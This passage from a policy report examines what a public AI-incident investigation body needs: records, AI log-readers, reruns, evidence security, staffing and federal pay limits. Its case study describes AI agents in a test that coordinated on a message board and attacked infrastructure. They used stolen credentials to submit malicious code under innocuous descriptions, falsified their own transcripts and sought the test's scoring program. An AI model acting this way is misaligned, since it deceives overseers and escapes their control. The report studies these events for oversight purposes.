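OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts it had selected. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its actions, their results and the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

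On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts that OpenAI's staff had picked out as relevant were enough. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts therefore covered less than a third of the activity.

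For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board during the incident and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set, though the true share could still be about 95%. They estimate that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many lacked short stretches.

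The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. They found clear cases in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

An investigation body should therefore ask for records by a rule it can check, such as every agent that used a given system between two dates. It would also need the right to insist on receiving those records. OpenAI initially told the team that assembling the wider set would take substantial extra time, and later changed its mind voluntarily.

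The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. As a check, they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. In their own tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

### Using AI models to read the logs

The combined set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even at one million tokens each, the set would hold close to a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or 36 working years, to read it.

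The team gave most of this reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. The agents went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to warn a human. Other agents then examined the most striking examples and wrote them up.

This produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. Wijk and colleagues say they lacked the time to read much of the output from three of the twelve passes. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits, which helped a lot, but there were still only three people to judge the results. A public body that doubled its computing budget without adding experienced readers would soon have the same problem.

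Some of the agents' work was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another listed nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The search for attempts to warn humans returned ten examples, three to six of which were real, and none of those agents had gone on to warn anyone. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

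Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarized the transcripts, was one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that its summaries often repeated the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the concern might have been overstated. The investigators saw no specific evidence that the model was misleading them on purpose, but doubted they would have noticed if it had been.

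OpenAI also controlled how the tool worked. Its safety filters at first interfered with the analysis, presumably because the logs were full of hacking, and OpenAI had to switch them off for the team.

A public body could use another developer's model instead, but few companies would want their confidential logs sent to a competitor. The better option is probably to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines the body controls. The body would have to pay for those machines, and the model might be less capable than the developer's own. Staff should first test whichever model they use by hiding known events in sample transcripts and counting how many it finds. They could also have two unrelated models read the same records and send the disagreements to a person. Reading everything twice would have roughly doubled the $400,000.

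### The records an investigator needs

A year before the attack, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) set out what investigators should be able to request. It groups the causes of an incident into three types. System factors include the model's training, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the agent's task and the tools and information available to it. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply that the model has a human-like mind.

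Investigators need three kinds of records to tell these causes apart. The table compares them with the records the outside team had in the Hugging Face case.

| Record | What it includes | What the outside team had |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, information the agent received, written reasoning, actions, times | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, but no times for single actions |
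| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, training methods, change logs, a way to run the model | General descriptions of two models; no access to the main one; training outside the agreed questions |
| Information about tools | Version, permissions, stored data, errors, how the agent got access | A copy of the main message board and answers from staff; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

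The team could therefore describe what the agents did much better than it could explain how training had prepared them to do it. The public has only OpenAI's account of the effect of training. The company found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. No outsider has checked this finding, which may describe the most important cause of the incident.

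Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period and extend that period when an investigation may follow. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Thirty days would be too short for an incident like this one, because OpenAI's list of key events starts on 20 April, three months before the company connected its agents to the attack.

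Investigators also need some of the same information from other companies. The Hugging Face agents ran code in a workload that another firm's customer had set up and stored files in a stranger's account on a third service. A developer's logs would show only the requests its agents sent and the replies they got.

### Running the model again

Reruns like those described earlier need the exact version of the model, with the same settings and surrounding software. The outside team could not rerun the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. After the incident the company deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment and preserved the evidence, but it also prevented experiments. A public body would need the power to have a sealed model reopened under supervision. Because the model had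 already escaped one test environment, any new environment would have to be more secure, and probably more expensive.

Reruns matter because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acted, as Ezell and colleagues point out. The investigators' AI agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 had written about getting at the program that scored their tests, or at information about it. That is a plausible motive, but the investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully, and even a careful check would have shown only what the agents wrote.

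Some evidence does not depend on the agents' own words. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. This fits the idea that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give agents impossible tasks with little room to reason and solvable tasks with a lot. The main reason to employ machine-learning researchers is to design such experiments.

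OpenAI did run one relevant experiment. It reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. It names ChatGPT's software in one passage and that of Codex, its coding product, in another. The result favors the company and may well be right, but the outside team's terms did not cover checking it.

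Checking the effect of the change would take a lot of computing. If agents attacked infrastructure in 5% of runs before the change and 0.05% afterwards, investigators would need about 6,000 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the new rate was below 0.05%. At an assumed $100 a run, that would cost $600,000. The earlier example of ten conditions and 590 runs would cost $59,000. With another $400,000 for reading the logs, computing for a major case might cost between $450,000 and $1 million.

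This estimate is sensitive to the assumed price, and runs of several million tokens could cost well over $100 each. It also treats each run as separate. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents influenced one another, and reproducing this would require running many of them at the same time.

### Keeping the evidence safe

The outside team worked at OpenAI's offices and had no direct access to the evidence after leaving. This spared METR and Redwood the expense of guarding it, but the investigators could not recheck the evidence while they were writing, and they mark several passages in their analysis that they could not confirm after leaving. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the company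 removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning, so outsiders rely heavily on those extracts.

Holding the evidence elsewhere also has risks. METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders attacked its systems twice earlier in the year and stole a key for running public AI models in March. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time. A government body with several developers' logs would be a more attractive target.

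For most cases, the cheapest arrangement would be a secure room at the developer's premises and a legal right to return to it until the final report is published. Investigators could also take a digital fingerprint of every file on the first day, which would reveal any later change. They would have to act quickly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained control of the system that stored it by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not alter the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out.

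### An investigation that stopped too early

OpenAI's staff had looked into some of the same behaviour before the attack. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test and saw that the agents were using a software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. By the next day they had closed the gaps they knew about.

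The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet on 8 July.

This was quick and reasonably thorough security work. It dealt with how the agents had got in, but their reasons for trying, and for cooperating, remained when the tests restarted. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the importance of the agents' communication, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now plans to specify which security and safety teams must take part when a model misbehaves.

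This first response relied on much the same skills as those on the staff list in Senator Markey's bill. The later inquiries also needed people who study model behaviour.

Neither August report fully covers the human decisions. The outside team asked about the agents, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its early response. To find out why staff let the test continue on 27 June, an investigator would interview the people on call, read their instructions and ask what pressure they were under to finish.

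### People and time

The table gives a rough estimate of how many full-time staff two kinds of investigation would need. A narrow inquiry would last four months and answer questions like the outside team's, with enough time to check the AI agents' work. A full inquiry would last nine months and also cover training, safeguards, management decisions and other companies' systems.

| Role | Main work | Narrow, 4 months | Full, 9 months |
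|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | Sets the questions, runs interviews, settles the findings | 1 | 1 |
| Machine-learning researchers | Design reruns, judge stated reasoning, examine training | 1 | 2 |
| Log and data engineers | Check completeness, build the timeline, run the AI readers | 1 | 2 |
| Security forensic analyst | Traces access and compares the records of different companies | 0.5 | 1 |
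| Specialist in organisations | Examines decisions, procedures and workload | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Evidence security engineer | Protects files and the environment for reruns | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lawyer | Obtains records and settles what the body can publish | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Technical writer | Drafts the report and manages corrections | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.5 | 8 |

The estimate is 18 person-months for a narrow inquiry and 72 for a full one. The narrow figure is about six times the most the outside team could have worked. It is deliberately higher because OpenAI's own staff collected the evidence for that team, and the investigators describe their answers as preliminary.

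The full figure is easier to compare with the record of existing boards. The Chemical Safety Board has about five staff for each open case and takes a year or a little more to report, which comes to between 60 and 80 person-months. The Cyber Safety Review Board's seven posts and reviews of five to eight months come to 35 to 56 person-months, plus the members' own time. Both figures include administrative staff, whom an AI investigation body would need in addition to the roles in the table.

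The estimate rests mainly on one unusually complicated incident. Most of the cases developers disclosed in 2026 would need much less work. One person could probably establish in a few weeks how a model under test came to file 20 visa applications. Better AI readers might also reduce the work, although the time needed to check their output would grow first.

Two full inquiries a year would take 144 person-months. A week of staff time on each of the 90 or so incidents that developers might disclose in a year would add about 21 more. The total is 165 person-months, or about 14 people working full time on cases. A body would need 18 specialists to have three people for each essential skill, which would leave some room for training, leave and an unexpected third case.

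## Hiring machine-learning experts on public pay

Several of the 18 specialists an AI investigation body would need could earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. Most of the difference is stock, which a public body can't offer. It can narrow the gap in salary if its founding law allows, and it can offer work that companies don't. Governments that have tried to hire such specialists since 2023 have had mixed results, and low pay is only part of the reason.

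### The federal ceiling

In 2026 the base salary for GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, runs from $126,384 to $164,301. Employees in expensive areas get a supplement, but the total cannot exceed $197,200, the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees (White House, 2025). The cap limits pay even in ordinary places such as Dallas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's grades follow the General Schedule, and its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* covers staff in the Dallas area. The last three of the ten steps in grade 15 all pay $197,200, and the top step would pay about $209,000 without the cap.

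Replacing grades with broad pay bands doesn't raise the limit on pay. The Commerce Department uses a few such bands for some of its staff, but the top rates in its *Special Pay Tables* (2026) also stop at $197,200.

Pay is worse for temporary experts. Congress lets the NTSB hire individual consultants at no more than the GS-15 daily rate. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* puts that rate at $484.48 to $629.84, with no supplement for location, and suggests that managers start at the bottom of the range unless they can document a higher private salary. A consultant on the top rate who worked every weekday of a four-month inquiry would earn about $55,000. An OpenAI security engineer's base salary works out to at least $1,190 a day. The cap applies only to individuals, so an agency can pay more for the same person's time by contracting with their employer, but it then also has to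 deal with the employer's interests.

If an AI body modelled on the NTSB paid staff above the cap, its researchers could also earn more than the members who vote on their reports, because the law places NTSB members at level IV of the Executive Schedule. Universities and hospitals accept similar pay arrangements, but the politicians who write the budget may not like them.

### What AI developers pay

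Companies that sponsor foreign workers for H-1B visas have to tell the government what salary they will pay. Business Insider has collected these filings for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) lists the OpenAI salaries, and Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore* gives Anthropic's. All the figures are base salaries, before bonuses and stock.

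| Job | Base salary |
|---|---|
| Federal GS-15, highest possible | $197,200 |
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000 to $685,000 |
| OpenAI research engineer | $210,000 to $460,000 |
| OpenAI security engineer | $310,000 to $325,000 |
| OpenAI intelligence and investigations staff | $320,000 to $382,500 |
| Anthropic reinforcement learning researcher | $112,778 to $500,000 |
| Anthropic technical staff, general title | $133,952 to $1,380,000 |
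| Anthropic commercial lawyer | $198,765 to $320,000 |

The filings cover only foreign workers, most of whom a federal agency couldn't hire because its jobs generally require US citizenship. They also give salary ranges without medians. Anthropic uses the same general technical title for new researchers and senior executives, and its top figure is one of only two salaries above $1 million among roughly 80 jobs.

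The bottom of Anthropic's salary ranges overlaps with federal pay, so a junior researcher might give up little or no salary by joining an investigation body, but an experienced one would give up a lot. OpenAI's highest-paid research scientist in the filings earned about 3.5 times the federal cap. The gap also affects other staff. Pay for OpenAI's investigations staff starts at 62% above the cap, and Anthropic's lowest-paid commercial lawyer earns slightly more than the most senior GS-15.

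Stock widens the pay gap much further. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100,000 each per month, according to Hale's (2026) *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About $1.1 billion of that was stock, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. The remaining $611 million covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, they would come to about $460,000 per employee a year, roughly twice the NTSB's $235,000 in pay and benefits per FTE. Stock would add about $830,000.

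These are averages across all staff, including sales and finance, and are probably too low. The calculation divides by headcount at the end of the quarter, although Anthropic had been growing fast, from about 940 people at the end of 2024. In June the company also still had $26.8 billion in stock costs to enter in its accounts over the following years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

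OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across some 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* uses the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has 110 staff, to calculate an average of about £791,000 in salary and £1.5 million in stock for the same year. The salary figure may include the one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, that OpenAI gave research and engineering staff that August. The stock figures are accounting values, and employees of a private company can sell their shares only when it arranges a sale.

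An experienced researcher at a leading developer probably earns a salary of $300,000 to $500,000, plus stock worth more than the salary. The federal pay cap is between two-fifths and two-thirds of the salary alone.

The offers that made headlines in 2025 were far larger. Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that Meta was offering his staff $100 million bonuses, though he said at the time that nobody had accepted one, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). These offers are a poor guide to the pay an investigation body has to compete with, because they went to a few dozen people it would not need and would not be able to hire.

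Meta's hiring in summer 2025 suggests that money doesn't guarantee loyalty. The company hired about 50 researchers, and several had left by September. Observer's *Meta’s Superintelligence Lab Faces Wave of Departures After High-Profile Hires* (2025) mentions one who returned to OpenAI within weeks and another who completed the paperwork but never turned up. Most of the 50 stayed, but some researchers evidently care a good deal about where they work and with whom.

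People who leave an AI developer for a government job can lose stock awards as well as salary. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic employees held awards for about 1.03 billion shares that they would receive only if they kept working there. At $83 a share, those awards average about $16 million per employee. They are surely distributed very unevenly, but many employees would forfeit more by resigning now than they would earn in an entire federal career.

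The same wealth could help recruitment later. Employees who have sold some stock can afford to take a public salary, and Anthropic's stock market listing has given many of them the chance to sell. Eligible staff can sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Some will leave in 2027 with enough money to do whatever work interests them. Federal conflict-of-interest law would generally require them to sell their remaining shares before investigating Anthropic.

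### Ways round the ceiling

Congress has given many agencies permission to pay more, hire faster or appoint people for limited terms.

| Route | Highest salary in 2026 | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | $197,200 | Needs a shortage of candidates or a critical need |
| Senior-level and scientific posts | $228,000 | $209,600 without a certified appraisal system |
| Government-wide critical-position pay | $253,100, or more if the president agrees | 800 posts across the government |
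| Energy Department science staff | $228,000, plus up to $25,000 in extra payments | 60 people |
| NIST critical technical experts | About $292,000 | 15 people, until August 2027 |
| Financial regulators' own scales | Each regulator decides | Pay must stay comparable across regulators |
| Six-year appointments in education research | GS-15 maximum, with some exceptions | 30 days' public notice of each job |

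In late 2023, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, opened direct hire to several kinds of AI job across the government. The faster process could make it easier to recruit researchers. The Chemical Safety Board takes 161 days to hire an investigator, and a researcher with a private offer is unlikely to wait five months for a lower-paid job.

The senior-level and scientific posts are meant for experts who manage few people, like most of the researchers an AI body would want. The higher pay limit in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* applies only to agencies with an approved system for judging these employees' performance. A new agency would presumably start without one and could pay at most $209,600, only 6% more than an ordinary GS-15 can earn.

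Critical-position pay goes higher, but an agency has to justify each post to OPM, and few have done so. Some agencies have their own version. The one Congress gave NASA, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Pay authority for critical positions*, limits an employee's total cash pay, including bonuses, to the vice president's official salary, which is about $292,000 in 2026. A pay freeze has kept vice presidents' actual pay lower. At the Energy Department, the under secretary for science can appoint 60 people outside the civil service rules, according to CustomsMobile's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*.

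NIST, which includes the AI testing centre, has the most relevant authority. The law in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts* lets the Commerce secretary appoint up to 15 people without the usual rules on classification and competition, and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That maximum is near the lower end of OpenAI's pay range for research scientists. With benefits at the NTSB's rate of 37%, it comes to $400,000 per person, the figure used for every employee in the 2024 proposal for a reporting office.

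The authority expires on 9 August 2027. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, would extend it by two years, but the bill will lapse with the current Congress. At a committee session in June, Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Unless the new Congress acts within about seven months, the main federal route for hiring AI researchers above the pay cap will close just as an investigation body might be starting up.

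Financial regulators have the most freedom in setting pay. In 1989, Congress let the bank regulators, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, set their own pay scales, and it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the same power in 2002. Congress reasoned that these agencies hire from banks and law firms that pay much more than the government. The law sets no single dollar limit, but it requires the regulators to keep their pay comparable so that they don't bid against each other.

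The same reasoning applies to an AI body, but the funding comes from different places. Bank regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, so higher salaries don't compete with schools or highways for appropriations. An investigation body that depends on Congress could have the legal authority to pay $350,000 but not the money. A separate pay scale for the whole agency would also be excessive, since it would hire most of its staff in the ordinary Washington job market. Special rates for a few posts would cost much less and be easier to defend.

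Fixed terms might attract researchers who would accept a lower salary for two or three years but not for a whole career. *Scientific or technical employees*, a law published on CustomsMobile, lets the director of the Education Department's research institute appoint specialists for up to six years outside the normal hiring rules. Fixed terms also help keep an agency's expertise current, because knowledge of how developers train their models goes out of date quickly. But a major case can last 18 months, so a specialist on a two-year term could easily leave in the middle of one. A term of three or four years would be better.

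### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the closest thing the US government has to a pool of staff who could investigate an AI incident.

Congress allowed CAISSI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Filling all 15 of NIST's expert posts at the highest salary would cost CAISSI $4.4 million before benefits, nearly half its money, and it also has to pay everyone else and rent computing power. At the NTSB's average cost per full-time equivalent, $10 million would support 29 people in total.

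Members of Congress accept that this is too little. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure. The debate covered only authorization, not appropriation.

The centre's leadership has been the bigger problem. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as director. Within days it asked him to resign, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term, stayed about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director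 since.

Burns's dismissal matters for any AI investigation body because only a handful of companies train models as capable as the ones that broke out of their test environments in 2026, so a candidate who knows that work at first hand has very likely worked for one of them. If past employment at a developer disqualifies people, the body will have to choose from a much smaller group. A narrower rule that kept former Anthropic employees off Anthropic cases for a few years would deal with most of the conflict of interest and still let the body hire them. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the White House objected to a conflict of interest or to Anthropic in particular. Either way, qualified people will have noticed that a past job could end their appointment after a few days.

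The centre's independence has also shrunk. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that two former officials had described a looser arrangement, in which staff answered informally to a White House office. It added that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

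The move would be bad for investigators, who need companies and the public to believe that nobody edited their findings. Some people think it could bring the centre more influence and money, and that may be true for an office that advises the president.

### Britain and Brussels

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models and researches their risks. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about $80 million a year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI.

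The institute hired on salaries that were high for the British civil service but low for the industry. Its 2025 advertisements offered technical staff a total of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance that could be larger than the salary. The top package is worth about $194,000, slightly less than the American cap. OpenAI paid its London staff an average of five times as much in salary that year.

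So a government can hire good machine-learning researchers at close to GS-15 pay. But the institute, unlike CAISSI, had strong backing from successive governments, a budget that could pay for substantial computing power, and permission to publish. It also offered research work, which suits researchers better than writing accident reports would. An investigation body that matched the institute's pay without giving staff time for research would probably recruit less well.

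The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials. It hires technical specialists largely as contract agents, who are temporary employees on standard EU pay grades, and applicants generally have to be EU citizens. The Office shows that a public body can reach a reasonable size on standard pay. It is weaker evidence that such pay can attract enough specialists, because a regulator can use officials for most of its work and can require companies to explain themselves, while an understaffed investigator would find those explanations hard to check.

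### CISA's lost thousand

CISA, where Luttrell and Torres want to put their board, was large and well established, unlike CAISSI, but it lost about 1,000 workers during President Trump's second term.

The losses came from efforts to cut staff rather than from low pay. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, offered buyouts to staff who resigned by April 2025, and CISA tried to dismiss 130 recent recruits before a court stopped it. TechRadar's *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations* reported that month that the administration was considering up to 1,300 job cuts, about half of CISA's full-time staff. Two senior advisers resigned within an hour of each other.

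Better pay authority did not prevent staff losses either. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security opened a separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists, with salaries up to the vice president's. A board inside CISA might be able to use that system, which would be an advantage over the other proposals. But people joined it expecting stable jobs, and the government then took that stability away.

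CISA is now trying to hire hundreds of people, Starks reports, although its latest budget proposal calls for further cuts. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million for critical posts in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk. At the NTSB's average pay and benefits, that would fund about 250 people, a quarter of the number who left. Recruits will also need time to learn the work.

The departures have left many security specialists outside government who know how federal systems work and have held clearances, and an investigation body could recruit from them. Some would come back for a job in an agency with its own statute. Others will now distrust federal employment, and nobody yet knows which group is larger.

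### What the job offers besides money

Recruiters mention mission most often as the attraction, and there is some evidence that it matters. An Anthropic engineer resigned in 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI development. In October one of OpenAI's safety managers left, saying that the company's internal culture was "broken", according to Infobae. People like these might want to work for an independent investigator. But two resignations don't show that there are many such candidates, and researchers with these concerns can also go to nonprofits that hire faster. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, work for such nonprofits.

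Access is a stronger selling point. A researcher at one company sees only that company's failures, while an investigator with legal powers could examine models from all the developers, including models that were never released, and compare what went wrong, which no other job would offer. Government testers already have some of this access through a voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order in June 2026, under which developers can share a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other partners. The attraction would weaken if the law governing the body let companies refuse access. It would also weaken if OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators as much access as they have promised, because those evaluators would compete for the same recruits, probably with higher salaries.

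Publication matters because researchers build careers on published work. The NTSB publishes detailed evidence under its own name, and an AI body could go further by letting staff publish their methods as research papers. CAISSI's silence since the summer shows how quickly an administration can withdraw this benefit. A clause in the founding law requiring the body to publish its reports, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details, would reassure more applicants than a promise from the agency's leaders.

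The job's career value would probably help the body recruit. Companies would want to hire somebody who had investigated several major incidents, much as law firms hire former prosecutors. Federal ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer to the government on a specific case they worked on, but this would be a minor restriction for researchers and a more serious one for lawyers. Even if its specialists left every three years, the body would still have a steady flow of applicants, provided that the job had a good reputation. But investigators who expect to work for a developer next may go easy on it, so the body would need rules about negotiating a job while a case is open.

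The government has traditionally offered job security to make up for low pay. That offer is much less persuasive now that CISA has lost 1,000 people and the president has tried to close the Chemical Safety Board six times. Senior researchers may not care much, because they could find another job quickly. Job security matters more to the engineers, lawyers and managers whom the body would want to keep for 20 years.

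### Which jobs need frontier researchers

To investigate airliner accidents, the NTSB hires engineers who understand aircraft well enough to test the manufacturer's explanation, rather than the people who design them. It teaches these engineers how to investigate and, according to its latest budget request, will keep training them as the technology changes. An AI body could fill most of its posts the same way.

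The exceptions are the people who design the experiments. They have to know which results would be misleading and recognise when a developer's account of its training doesn't make sense. Textbooks lag well behind current practice, so the three people the body needs for this work should have trained or tested leading models recently. At least one should have done so inside a developer, because outsiders rarely see how developers make training decisions.

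Examining a model's internal workings also takes research experience, but fewer of the people who have it work for developers. Many work for universities and nonprofits, which pay much less than OpenAI does. A salary of $197,200 could be a raise for someone leaving a university, including some experts on testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, for example, who told the Associated Press that evaluators have to look at every step an agent takes as well as the final result, is about to become an assistant professor at Berkeley.

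The other four skills are easier to find or teach:

- Log recovery needs data engineers, who can learn the formats that AI agents produce.
- Evidence security needs experienced security engineers. They are expensive, but the whole economy employs them, and former CISA staff are an obvious source.
- Understanding organisations is a job for human performance specialists like the NTSB's.
- Legal demands need lawyers with experience of investigations. A few weeks of technical training would probably be enough.

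AI tools may reduce the number of experts an investigation body needs, since a trained engineer using AI agents to read logs can do work that once required a much larger group. But somebody has to catch the agents' mistakes, as the Hugging Face team did, so there is a case for keeping a few very good researchers rather than replacing them with a larger number of cheaper staff.

The federal cap is therefore a serious obstacle to hiring about six of the 18 specialists, and close to prohibitive for perhaps only three of them. Paying all six the vice president's salary instead of $197,200 would cost about $570,000 more a year before benefits, or 4% of the Chemical Safety Board's appropriation. The body would need its own authority to pay these salaries, since NIST's belongs to the Commerce secretary. Limiting that authority to ten posts, with terms of up to four years, would leave room in case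 the estimate of six is too low.

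## Industry staff on loan: what they add and what they put at risk

If an AI investigation body can't hire the few frontier researchers it needs, it could borrow them. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic might lend someone for a year and keep paying a salary that the government can't match. But the body would spend most of its time investigating those companies, so a loan could damage trust in the body enough to outweigh the savings in wages.

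### Who pays the borrowed expert

| Arrangement | Who pays the person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a company | The company, the body or both | Joins the staff for a fixed time |
| Part-time board seat | The person's ordinary employer | Questions witnesses and votes on reports |
| NTSB party system | The company involved in the accident | Helps establish facts, without a vote |
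| Federal exchange with universities and nonprofits | The two employers agree a split | Joins the staff for up to four years |
| BRIDGE AI Act pilot | Not reported | Would bring AI expertise to CISA |
| Outside evaluation | A nonprofit or the developer | Examines what the developer agrees to show |

A secondee works for a public body for a fixed time and then returns to their original employer. Federal law generally forbids a full-time official to take a private salary for government work, so a company can keep paying its secondee only where Congress has made an exception. One exception lets the Defense Department exchange staff with companies. The law denies those secondees access to trade secrets and other private information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Under a similar rule, an AI investigation body would have to keep a seconded researcher from seeing most of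 the evidence from developers that compete with the researcher's employer.

The main exchange scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, covers universities, state governments and some nonprofits but not companies. An AI body could use it to borrow a university specialist in the internal workings of models, but not a developer's employee who recently trained a leading model.

The BRIDGE AI Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in November 2026, might fill that gap. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA would bring in specialists from companies, universities, national laboratories and federally funded research centres. Infosecurity Magazine describes the Act's pilot as a recruitment programme, so the specialists might join CISA permanently instead of returning to their employers. Neither account mentions who would pay them or what information they could see. Those two details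 would matter a good deal if Congress also put the ROOT CAUSE Act's board inside CISA, because the pilot would then be an obvious source of machine-learning staff for the board.

Outside evaluators don't join the government. METR and Redwood Research took no money from OpenAI for their study of the Hugging Face attack, but they needed OpenAI's permission to see anything. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft Great American AI Act, the government would certify outside auditors, but the developers they audit would hire them. Those auditors would depend on developers for both fees and access.

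### What borrowed staff add

The best reason to borrow industry staff is that their knowledge is current. Much of what investigators need to know about training a frontier model is never published, such as which shortcuts a team took or which warning signs it usually ignores. In the Hugging Face case, the outside team had to ask repeatedly before OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the message board. Someone who had worked with those systems might have asked for it on the first day.

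Borrowing staff can also be faster than hiring them. The Chemical Safety Board takes 161 days to hire an investigator, but a lending agreement signed in advance could supply someone within days if the person already had any clearance the case required. Logs and memories are freshest in the first weeks after an incident.

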